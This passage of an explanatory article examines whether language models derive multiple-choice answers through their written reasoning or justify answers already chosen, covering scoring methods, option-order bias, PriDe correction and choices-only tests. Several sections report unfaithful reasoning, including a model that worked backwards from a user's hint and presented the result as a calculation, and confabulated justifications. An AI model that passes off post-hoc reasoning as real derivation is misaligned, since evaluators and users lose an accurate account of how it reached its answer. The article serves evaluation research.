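# Do Language Models Reason Before Answering Multiple-Choice Questions or Justify an Answer Already Chosen?

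## How a language model answers a multiple-choice question, and what preselecting an answer would mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers and outside evaluators often test such models with multiple-choice questions. The model receives a question with a few lettered options, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Many models now write out several lines or pages of steps before they pick an option. Sometimes those steps lead to the answer, but the model may also have had an answer before the first step, in which case the text only justifies it. The difference matters to anyone who treats a high score as evidence of reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other.

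Much of the research uses three benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. GPQA has very hard questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. According to a description on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, such experts get 34 percent right outside their own field, even when they can use Google and spend more than half an hour. ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) has school science questions.

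An invented question will serve as the example from here on:

> A coat costs 150 dollars. A shop raises the price by 20 percent, then cuts the new price by 20 percent. What does the coat cost now?
>
> A. 150 dollars
> B. 144 dollars
> C. 156 dollars
> D. 120 dollars

The rise brings the price to 180 dollars and the cut takes off 36, which leaves 144. The answer is B.

### From the question to a letter

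The model receives the question and its options as one string of text, called the prompt. Software cuts the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. As Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains, the model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. The software selects a token, often the most probable, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

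Evaluators take the model's choice from this process in three ways. The oldest requires no writing at all. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token:

choice = the letter L in {A, B, C, D} with the highest p(L | prompt)

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.21, B 0.48, C 0.09 and D 0.05. The evaluator counts B as the model's answer and ignores the remaining 0.17, which is spread over all other tokens. This method can overstate a model's ability. In an example from Hugging Face, the most probable next word was "Zygote", which was not an option, but the original MMLU scoring code still gave the model the point because the correct letter ranked highest of the four. An evaluator can also have the model write a single letter. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, chose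 this method for Stanford's leaderboard, partly because many companies' interfaces no longer provided token probabilities. Both methods produce a direct answer, which is the option a model gives when it must answer at once, with no written reasoning.

The two methods can disagree about the same model on the same question. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first-token letter with the option chosen in the model's written reply. For Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model, the two differed on 51.4 percent of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9 percent by first token and 41.0 percent by text. In *Look at the Text* (2024), accuracy for Gemma-7b-Inst, another small model, was 30.2 percent by first token and 50.8 percent by text. Some mismatches occur simply because a chat model opens with "Sure" or declines to answer. The mismatch also shrank with size, to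 13.2 percent for the largest Llama 2 model, and all of these models are old. Still, a first-token letter that differs from the final one is weak evidence that the model's choice changed as it wrote, because the two methods may measure different things.

A second way is to ask for written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. EvalScope's *GPQA Diamond* uses a typical prompt for a 198-question version of GPQA, with instructions to think step by step and end with a line that gives the letter. The evaluator scores that line and usually ignores the rest.

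The third way applies to reasoning models. Developers train these models to write long reasoning before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of giving it texts to imitate. The models reason this way without being told to. Many put the reasoning between special markers, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes, and give the final answer after the closing marker.

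Scores from different methods are not comparable. Mai and Liang give the example of Google's Gemini Ultra, which scored 83.7 percent on MMLU with ordinary prompting and 90.04 percent with a method that combined written reasoning with a further selection step. More important for the present question, the final letter after written reasoning is still a next-token prediction, with all the earlier text as part of its input. The text can therefore influence the letter, but the procedure does not guarantee that it does.

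### What happens before the first word

A language model computes before it writes anything. Each token passes through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components as attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. Even the two small models studied in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) have 28 and 36 layers. The whole coat question has gone through every layer before the model prints its first letter.

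Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model can use an intermediate step without writing it down. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Inside the model, they found a group of signals that stood for Texas, between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they suppressed the Texas signals and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it was using the intermediate step. The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the experiment shows that such steps can happen but not how often they do.

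Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested how well models answer questions that chain facts together when they can't write out their reasoning. An example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-fact questions and 34 percent of the three-fact questions right, while the much older GPT-4 got 9.7 and 3.9 percent. On four-fact questions, every model was at or near chance.

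A model may therefore have computed an early answer rather than guessed it. It might work out the 180 internally, and then the 144, before it writes anything. But a single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence. Writing "180" gets around this limit, because the next pass can start from the written number. This is the usual explanation of why written reasoning helps most on long problems.

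Greenblatt also added meaningless filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-fact questions rose from 46 to 60 percent. The filler contained no reasoning and only gave the model more positions at which to compute. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three things that most experiments change together: the content of the written text, the model's hidden states, and the amount of computation. Wang argues that hidden states should be the default explanation, with exceptions for tasks that require the model to write out its steps. Whether or not that is right, a higher score when a model writes first does not by itself show that the content of the steps helped, though it may have.

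### Four ways to arrive at 144

A preselected answer is one already settled inside the model before it writes the reasoning that appears to lead to it. Post-hoc reasoning is written reasoning that supports a preselected answer but did not produce it. Faithfulness is how closely written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use these terms in much the same way in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, but call the answer "pre-committed" rather than preselected.

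Suppose a model writes a few lines about the coat and ends with "ANSWER: B". This could have happened in at least four ways.

In **derivation**, the model has not chosen an answer when it begins, and the text it writes produces one, so the reasoning is not post-hoc. For example, the model writes 150 × 1.2 = 180 and uses the 180 to get 144. If someone changed the 180 to 170 along the way, the model would end at 136. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports behavior of this kind. Its experiments stopped a model after each step and asked for the answer immediately. Early in the text, the answer was almost never available (under 5 percent by the paper's measure), and it became available gradually as the model wrote more steps.

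**Recall.** The puzzle is familiar, so the model recalls that a price raised 20 percent and then cut 20 percent ends at 96 percent of where it started. It has the answer, 144, before it writes a word, and then explains it correctly, perhaps in exactly the lines that a derivation would contain. This is post-hoc reasoning, even though every line is true. Results from Cox and colleagues suggest where to expect it. When Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, wrote before answering, its accuracy rose from 65.4 to 89.6 percent on logical deduction, but only from 87.4 to 87.8 percent on spotting anachronisms. The model can hardly have needed the writing for the second task.

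**Attraction.** The model chooses B because of its letter, its place in the list, or a cue such as a user's remark that B looks right, rather than because of the content of the options. It then writes reasoning to support B. It might write that two opposite changes of 20 percent always cost a seller six dollars, so a 150-dollar coat ends up at 144 dollars. The rule is false (a 300-dollar coat would lose twelve dollars), but 144 is correct. Cox and colleagues use the term confabulation for cases where a model states false premises to support its answer. They also describe non-entailment, in which the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. Both are post-hoc reasoning when the answer came first.

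**Working backwards** means that the model starts from the options. It may do so openly, as in "Try B. 144 divided by 0.8 is 180, and 180 divided by 1.2 is 150, so B fits." Here the text did produce the choice, and it is a faithful account of an ordinary exam technique. In the concealed version, which is post-hoc reasoning, the model first takes 144 from the list, finds an intermediate figure that leads to it, and presents the result as a forward calculation. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing something very similar. The task included taking the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot compute directly, and then multiplying by 5. The user said that working it out by hand had given 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. Because a hint supplied the target, this example is also partly a case of attraction, and real cases will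 often be mixed in this way.

Reasoning can be post hoc without being unfaithful. For example, a model might write "this is a known puzzle and the answer is 96 percent of the price; here is a check", which openly presents the reasoning as a check on an answer it already had.

### Which cases matter for a benchmark

A reasoning benchmark is meant to measure derivation. Attraction is the clearest threat to this, because the model gets the point for a choice that had nothing to do with the question. Concealed working backwards is nearly as bad. Open working backwards is honest but changes what the test measures, because checking a candidate price is easier than finding one, and outside an exam nobody supplies the candidates.

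Recall is harder to judge. If the model worked the answer out in its layers, as with Dallas and Austin, it did reason, and the benchmark is wrong only if its users claim that the written steps were the reasoning. If the model had simply memorized this puzzle, the score measures knowledge. How the model got the answer may not matter to a user who just wants the right price. Cox and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning may be useful when the early answer is correct, but causes problems when the model reasons from a false one.

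A correct answer does not show which of these cases occurred, because the letter is B in all of them. Total scores do not help much either, because a model that works out 60 percent of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest will score about 70 percent, as will a model that works out 70 percent and gets the rest wrong.

A false premise in a model's explanation sometimes reveals that the model chose its answer first, as with the six-dollar rule, but a sound explanation is weak evidence that it didn't. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train a model to reason post hoc. The researchers put the correct answer into each training prompt, along with a request for plausible reasoning, and trained the model to reply with reasoning that had originally been written without access to the answer. The reasoning text was the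 same as in ordinary training, so a reader could not tell from it whether the prompt had included the answer.

### Settled on a letter, or settled on a content

A model may have preselected the letter B or the answer listed there, such as 144 dollars. If the evaluator moves 144 dollars to D and puts 120 dollars at B, a model that preselected the content will answer D, while one that preselected the letter will still answer B and have to justify 120 dollars in its explanation.

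A model can also arrive at 144 as soon as it has read the question, before any option appears, but it cannot determine which letter goes with 144 until it has read the list of options. Matching the content to its letter is a separate step, which *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls symbol binding. A model can fail at this step even when it has the right content.

Wong and colleagues found signs that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B select an option before selecting its letter. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, on the ARC-Easy questions. Just after the last option, a probe could predict the position in the list of the option the model would choose. To test whether the probe was detecting a letter, they reassigned the letters and left the option texts in place. The probe could still predict the position at that point but not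 the letter, which became readable only close to the answer itself. However, altering the early signal directly had little effect on the final letter, so the experiment did not show that the model's output depended on the information in that form. Both models are also small, and neither wrote any reasoning before answering.

The two senses call for different conclusions. An early letter is a fault under any reading of the score, since letters carry no information about coats. An early content may come from knowledge, from silent calculation, or from something in the wording of the options that makes 144 look like the sort of number an examiner would choose. It takes further tests to find out which. An evaluator would apply them roughly in this order:

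| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Reordering the options | Does the choice follow the content, the letter or the place in the list? |
| Withholding the question | How often can the model find the right option from the options alone? |
| Withholding the options | Can the model produce the answer with nothing to pick from? |
| Planting a cue | Does a hint move the choice, and does the explanation admit it? |
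| Cutting or altering the written reasoning | Does the answer change when the steps change? |
| Reading and changing the model's internal state | Is the answer present before the writing starts, and does altering it there alter the output? |
| Tracking the answer during the reasoning | At what point in the text does the answer stop changing? |

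## Reordering the options to see whether the choice follows content, letter or position

Reordering is the easiest of the tests to run and needs no access to the model's internals. The evaluator asks the same question several times with the options in different orders. The coat costs 144 dollars wherever 144 appears in the list, so a model that chooses by content should change its letter whenever 144 moves.

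A four-option question has 24 possible orders. Most evaluators settle for four of them, rotating the list so that every option spends one turn in every slot:

| Options in slots A, B, C, D | Model that follows content | Model that always picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 150, 144, 156, 120 | B (144) | B (144) |
| 144, 156, 120, 150 | A (144) | B (156) |
| 156, 120, 150, 144 | D (144) | B (120) |
| 120, 150, 144, 156 | C (144) | B (150) |

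Both models answer correctly in the original order, so only the other three orders can distinguish them. Across a benchmark, the evaluator can put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, and so on, and compare the four scores. The gap between the best and worst scores is a simple measure of option bias, a preference for an option because of its letter or its place in the list, regardless of its content.

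Models sometimes change their answers even when the options stay in the same order. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on the multiple-choice exam for Ukrainian appeal judges. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 8,128 identical prompts twice, with the sampling randomness set to zero, and gave a different letter on 1.6 percent of them. When the same prompts went through another company's servers, only 93.3 percent of the letters matched. An evaluator should therefore also repeat the original order, and attribute to reordering only the changes that exceed this background noise. If the budget is tight, varying the order is better than repeating it. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a comparison in which varying the order gave slightly more reliable results than extra repeats at the same cost.

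### Telling the letter from the place

On an ordinary question, A is always the first option, so a model that picks A too often may favor the letter (token bias) or the first place (position bias). To separate the two, the evaluator can shuffle the labels so that the list runs B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A model with token bias will then favor the third option, which is now labeled A, while a model with position bias will still favor the first. The evaluator can also replace the letters with digits or another alphabet, or remove the labels and have the model write out its chosen option. With no labels, only position bias is still possible.

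In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied option bias in 20 models. For each letter, they calculated the share of questions a model got right when that letter was the correct answer, and they used the standard deviation of these shares to measure bias. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters hardly changed it (5.1), but removing them reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that token bias, a preference for particular letters, was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

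The conclusion did not hold for every model tested. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without the option letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on some benchmarks. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy, because the evaluator then had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts, which is a poorer way to pose the question. Removing them is therefore not much use as a remedy for the bias.

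Ovcharov (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, that the bias depends first on position and second on the token. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2 percent of the time with Latin letters, 9.8 percent with Cyrillic letters and 9.0 percent with digits, so the label had little effect on how often it picked that option. The labels did affect how often it picked the last option, which ranged from 31.0 percent with digits to 47.7 percent with Cyrillic letters. The two studies differ in their models, language and prompts, and Ovcharov hid the questions from the models in this experiment. It seems safest to assume that the mix of token and position bias varies from model to model and has to be measured each time.

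### Why four accuracies must sum to one

A lopsided preference does not show that a model ignores what the options say, since it may do both at once. Ovcharov uses a neat check to separate them. Suppose that a model pays no attention to content and picks slot *j* with probability q(j). When the correct answer is in slot *j*, the model is right exactly when it happens to pick that slot:

accuracy with the correct answer in slot *j* = q(j)

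The model always picks one of the four slots, so the four probabilities sum to one, and so must the four accuracies:

accuracy(A) + accuracy(B) + accuracy(C) + accuracy(D) = 1

A model that ignores the content of the options might pick A 10 percent of the time, B 20, C 25 and D 45. If every correct answer is at D, it scores 45 percent, which looks well above chance. If every correct answer is at A, it scores 10. The scores for the four positions still add up to 100 percent and average 25, which is chance. A stronger preference can't raise that total, so any clear excess over 100 percent has to come from content.

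Ovcharov applied the check to 400 exam questions and showed the models only the options, so any result above one came from the options' wording. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2026) also examines this kind of success.

| Model | Gap between best and worst slot | Sum of the four accuracies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% |
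| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% |

Nova Pro had a moderate slot preference, and its average was not clearly different from chance (95 percent interval 23.9 to 30.4). Sonnet 4.6 had by far the strongest preference, scoring 12.2 percent with the correct answers at A and 65.0 percent with them at D, but its sum shows that it also used content. GPT-5.6 had almost no slot preference and made the most use of the options' content. Option bias and the use of content can therefore vary separately.

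A sum well above one proves that content played a part, but a sum of one doesn't rule this out, because a model may read the options and be misled as often as helped. When the question is visible, any competent model will easily exceed one (a perfect score in every slot gives four), so the difference in scores between slots is more useful than the sum.

An evaluator who has run only one order can still make a rough correction. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B picked A on 92 percent of the 8,128 Ukrainian questions, again without seeing them. The correct answer was at A in 29.0 percent of cases. Multiplying the model's share of picks for each slot by the share of correct answers there, then adding the four products, gives an expected score of 28.7 percent, close to its actual 29.2. Nearly all of the model's margin over the 25 percent expected from random guessing came from the correct answer being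 at A slightly too often.

### Older models and the PriDe correction

In 2023 the effects on ordinary benchmark scores were large. Zheng and colleagues moved the correct answers on MMLU to one slot at a time, with the questions visible and no written reasoning:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
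| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo when all the correct answers were at A, although it was 14 points behind in the original order. The preferred letters differed even between models of the same family trained on the same data, which counts against the simple explanation that one letter is more often correct in the training text.

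Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also studied reordering in 2023. According to Didenko and colleagues, they found losses of 13 to 75 percent when the options changed places and named position bias as a cause. Zheng and colleagues objected that the pair had not tested the effect of the letters separately and had used only two models, GPT-4 and InstructGPT.

The obvious remedy is to ask every question in every rotation and average the probabilities that each option's content receives. For four options this quadruples the cost. Zheng and colleagues devised a cheaper correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It rests on the assumption that the probability of a letter is a product of two independent parts:

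p(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(content behind the letter)

The prior is the model's leaning toward a letter before content comes into it. PriDe estimates it from a small sample and then divides it out:

1. Take a small share of the questions, for example 5 percent. Ask each in all four rotations and record the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For these questions, the averaged probabilities already give a corrected answer.
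2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its four probabilities. Every option has stood behind every letter once, so content adds the same amount to each letter's average, and any remaining difference is due to the prior. Convert the averages back into probabilities that sum to one.
3. Average these priors over the sampled questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once, in its original order. Divide the probability of each letter by that letter's prior and choose the largest result.

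Suppose the model gives the coat question probabilities of 0.46 for A, 0.31 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.08 for D. It would answer A, which is 150 dollars. Suppose also that the prior estimated from the sample is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the others. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.15 for A, 1.55 for B, 0.75 for C and 0.40 for D, so the corrected answer is B, which is 144 dollars. The model's bias toward the letter A had outweighed its preference for that answer.

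With a 5 percent sample, PriDe needs only 15 percent more queries than a normal run. The estimated priors were stable for samples between 2 and 20 percent of the questions. They also carried over reasonably well from one subject to another, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. PriDe doesn't separate token bias from position bias, because the letters stay in alphabetical order throughout. It also needs the letter probabilities, which GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide, so the researchers drew 100 answers per question instead. In a later paper, *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) deleted the model parameters that contributed to selection bias. They also tested adding an extra answer choice, which works on models whose parameters are not accessible.

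PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two. Letter preference therefore seems to matter mainly when the model rates two options about equally.

For the open models, all these measurements used the first-token method, and *My Answer is C* showed that this method's letter often differs from the one in the model's written reply. Part of the measured option bias may therefore come from the method and be absent from the answers a user would see. *Look at the Text* supports this. Where the two methods disagreed on more than half of the questions, the written answers were more robust to reordering than the first-token answers, even after the first-token answers were corrected with PriDe. To measure option bias in written answers, an evaluator has to reorder the options and read what the model writes.

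### Where reasoning models stand

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options for eight reasoning models on the US Law School Admission Test, which has five options per question. On 1,037 questions from ten past exams, shuffling barely changed the stronger models' accuracy. GPT-5 went from 98.8 to 98.7 percent, Claude Opus 4 from 97.9 to 98.0 and DeepSeek-R1 from 97.7 to 97.4. On a newer exam, Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly before the shuffle and missed one after it.

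At these scores, even a strong letter preference could go mostly unseen, because a model with high confidence in 98 of 100 answers might show it only on the other two. The result therefore doesn't show how the same models would behave on questions that are hard for them.

Ku's two small models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored between 56 and 64 percent and were much less stable. The shuffle turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 25 percent of the questions for one model and 30 percent for the other. Ku attributes this to randomness, because gains and losses were nearly equal (158 against 150 for the 7-billion-parameter model). That balance is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that always picks A will also gain about as many points as it loses if the correct answers are spread evenly over the slots before and after the shuffle. Two other results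 support Ku's explanation better. The models' letter choices did not depart significantly from an even distribution. And when Ku asked each question five times, the small models gave the same answer every time on only 35 and 45 percent of the questions, against 89 to 95 percent for the larger ones. Models that vary this much between attempts will change many answers after any shuffle.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison. They put the correct answer to each of about 14,000 MMLU questions at A, B, C and D in turn. Each of eight models answered directly and also after the instruction "Let's think step by step", with the built-in reasoning mode switched off. They repeated both conditions with five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the gap in points between the best and the worst slot for six of the models:

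| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Direct answer, five examples | Written reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Averaged over all eight models, written reasoning cut the gap from 8.0 to 3.5 points without examples and from 14.5 to 2.9 with them. But the gap doubled for DeepSeek-V3.2 without examples and rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points for GPT-5.2 with them. Solved examples can introduce a bias of their own, as the smallest model's 56.9-point gap shows, and researchers have exploited this by using examples whose answer is always A.

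The improvement is also less reliable outside English. Even with written reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's gap was 29.5 points in Arabic but only 2.9 in English.

Li and colleagues call models with a built-in reasoning mode nearly immune to position bias, based on tests of two models from one developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less biased with its reasoning mode on, while DeepSeek-V4 had so little bias left after ordinary written reasoning that its reasoning mode could hardly reduce it further. Ku's results are consistent with the claim, but Ku did not test it by comparing the effect of shuffling with and without reasoning. Evaluators can reasonably expect little option bias from a strong reasoning model on an English benchmark that it mostly solves, but they still need to test for it on hard questions and in other languages.

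### When written reasoning makes the bias larger

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, got the opposite result on a different kind of question. They asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, for example one with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and one with 12 and 20. More return comes with more risk, so neither choice is correct. They presented each pair in both orders and measured how strongly the model favored label A over label B:

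gap = log(p(A) / p(B))

bias = ½ × (gap in the original order + gap after the swap)

A preference for one of the portfolios changes sign when they swap places, so it cancels out of the sum and leaves the preference for the first option, which keeps its sign. A value of zero means no bias, and a positive value means a bias toward the first option, which was always labeled A. The table converts these values into the probability of picking the first of two equally attractive portfolios.

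| Model | Bias, direct answer | Bias, written reasoning | Chance of picking the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 54% → 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 59% → 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 67% → 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 58% → 24% |

Some of this increase reflects greater decisiveness, since Llama 3.1 8B also responded more strongly to the portfolios themselves when it reasoned in writing. But its bias toward the first option grew proportionally more. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, being listed first influenced the model's choice as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return when it answered directly, and about 14 points when it reasoned first. This equivalent return also rose for the other three models.

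The reversal for Qwen3 8B deserves less weight because the sign of its bias depended on which portfolio pairs Buchanan and Foster used, even without reasoning. When they estimated its direct-answer bias on randomly drawn pairs, it was already about −1. All four models are also small, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a large reasoning model.

The studies may conflict because their tasks differ, though neither study tested this. On a question with a right answer, written reasoning can produce a result that settles the choice. Once the model has written "144", only one option fits, and a slight bias toward the letter A no longer matters. Reasoning about two portfolios produces arguments for each and may leave the choice as open as before. The order of the options could then affect which portfolio the model discusses first or most favorably, and the rest of the text could build on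 that start.

Other results from Buchanan and Foster lend this some support. They sorted the portfolio pairs by difficulty and counted how often seven models, answering directly, picked the same position in both orders. Where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, this happened in none of 1,260 comparisons. It happened in 14 percent where the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42 percent where the two portfolios were of equal value to the model. Position affected the choice only when neither portfolio was better on both measures, much as PriDe mainly changed answers the model was unsure of.

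Qwen3 8B also appears in both studies. On MMLU, written reasoning reduced its gap from 6.6 to 5.0 points, while on the portfolios its bias grew in absolute terms. The prompts and measures differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable. A difference in task also does not explain why GPT-5.2 became more biased on MMLU when it had examples and reasoned. A proper test would give the same models both kinds of question in the same format, with and without written reasoning.

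Buchanan and Foster suggest that later text may depend on how the written reasoning began, or that the reasoning may rationalize the position bias. Only rationalization would be post-hoc reasoning, but their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### What a biased choice proves

If a model's choice changes more when the options are reordered than it does between identical runs, something other than content influenced the choice. This is a problem for the score, because some points depend on where the exam's author put the answer. But it doesn't show that the choice came before the reasoning. If a model reasons about the coat at length and answers B in the original order, but answers A when 144 dollars moves to D, its preference for a letter or position could have influenced the answer at several points.

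- The model may have settled on a letter before writing and then argued for whatever stood there, which is attraction followed by post-hoc reasoning.
- It may have started with no answer, examined the options from the top and stopped at the first one that seemed to work. The order then influenced the reasoning, and the reasoning produced the choice.
- It may have calculated 144 correctly and attached the wrong letter at the end. In that case the bias came in after the reasoning.

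The model's written reasoning can help narrow down where the order has its effect. If the model writes 144 in every order and only the final letter is wrong, the error is in the last step. If its reasoning supports 144 in one order and 150 in another, the order affected the reasoning or something before it. But the text will look much the same whether the model picked the letter first or reached it while reasoning.

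A stable choice doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to the answer. A model that recalls 144 as soon as it reads the question will pick 144 in every order and score perfectly in every position, though its written reasoning may have contributed nothing. Reordering can detect a preselected letter or position, but not preselected content, because the content moves with the option.

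## Withholding the question to see what the options alone give away

A model could preselect an answer's content from the list of options alone. In the choices-only test, an evaluator measures how much the list gives away by deleting the question, keeping the options and asking for a letter. For the coat question, the model would see only $150, $144, $156 and $120.

Even when the options are just four prices, a test-taker could arrive at the correct answer, 144, without seeing the question. One might notice that 120 is 20 percent less than 150, suspect a problem about percentages, and find that raising 150 by 20 percent and then cutting the result by 20 percent gives 144. Another might, with less effort, pick 144 because it is closest to the average of the four prices.

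A score from the options alone should be compared with the score from always picking the most frequent correct letter, which does at least as well as random guessing. On the Ukrainian judges' exam, A is correct slightly more often than it would be in an even split, so always picking A scores 28.9 percent. In Ovcharov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3 percent from the options alone, about 9 points above that baseline and 13 above random guessing.

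### Three explanations for the first results

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave the test to four older open models, including Llama 2 70B. They used ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. The prompt contained 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. The models beat the baseline of always choosing the most frequent correct letter in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. The largest margin was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have been enough to tell them apart.

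The researchers then tested three explanations, starting with the possibility that the models had memorized the benchmark. They put the question back but removed everything that distinguished the options, for example by printing the correct answer four times or leaving all four options blank. A model could then find the right letter only by remembering it, and the scores beat the baseline only once, barely. But this rules out only a memorized letter. A model that had seen the coat question in training might remember that 144 goes with those other three prices, and this test would not detect that. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, also report a strong correlation between choices-only success and contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data), so memorization remains a possible explanation.

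A second possibility was that some options look right on their own. When the models judged each option separately as true or false, they did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw the whole list, so they must have been comparing the options in the list.

The third possible explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored about as well this way as with the choices-only prompt, and in 11 of 12 cases they did better with the invented question than with a random one from the benchmark. The researchers also checked 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had invented an answerable question and picked the correct option. In 42 percent of them, the invented question had the same meaning as the original.

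### Twelve newer models, with and without reasoning

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues repeated the test on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They drew 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark covering 285 subjects. They prompted each model to use any strategy necessary and had it answer with and without the question, both directly and after written reasoning.

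All 12 models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC. Written reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the question visible, it helped in 25 of 36 by the count in the results section (the introduction says 27). The table gives choices-only accuracy, in percent, for six of the models:

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
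|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Models could therefore use most of what the options give away without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, GPT-5 Mini's score after reasoning fell from 52.9 to 48.5 percent on ARC, still far above chance. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high made its text much longer but improved its score only slightly. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses similar strategies at any length, but the evidence is weak because longer reasoning also helped little when the question was visible.

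The most worrying result for direct answers came from SuperGPQA, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with the question as without it. Their ordinary scores may therefore have come largely from the options. When the models reasoned first, the gap between the two scores widened noticeably. Either the content of the reasoning steps or the extra computation helped them use the question.

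### Five strategies in the written reasoning

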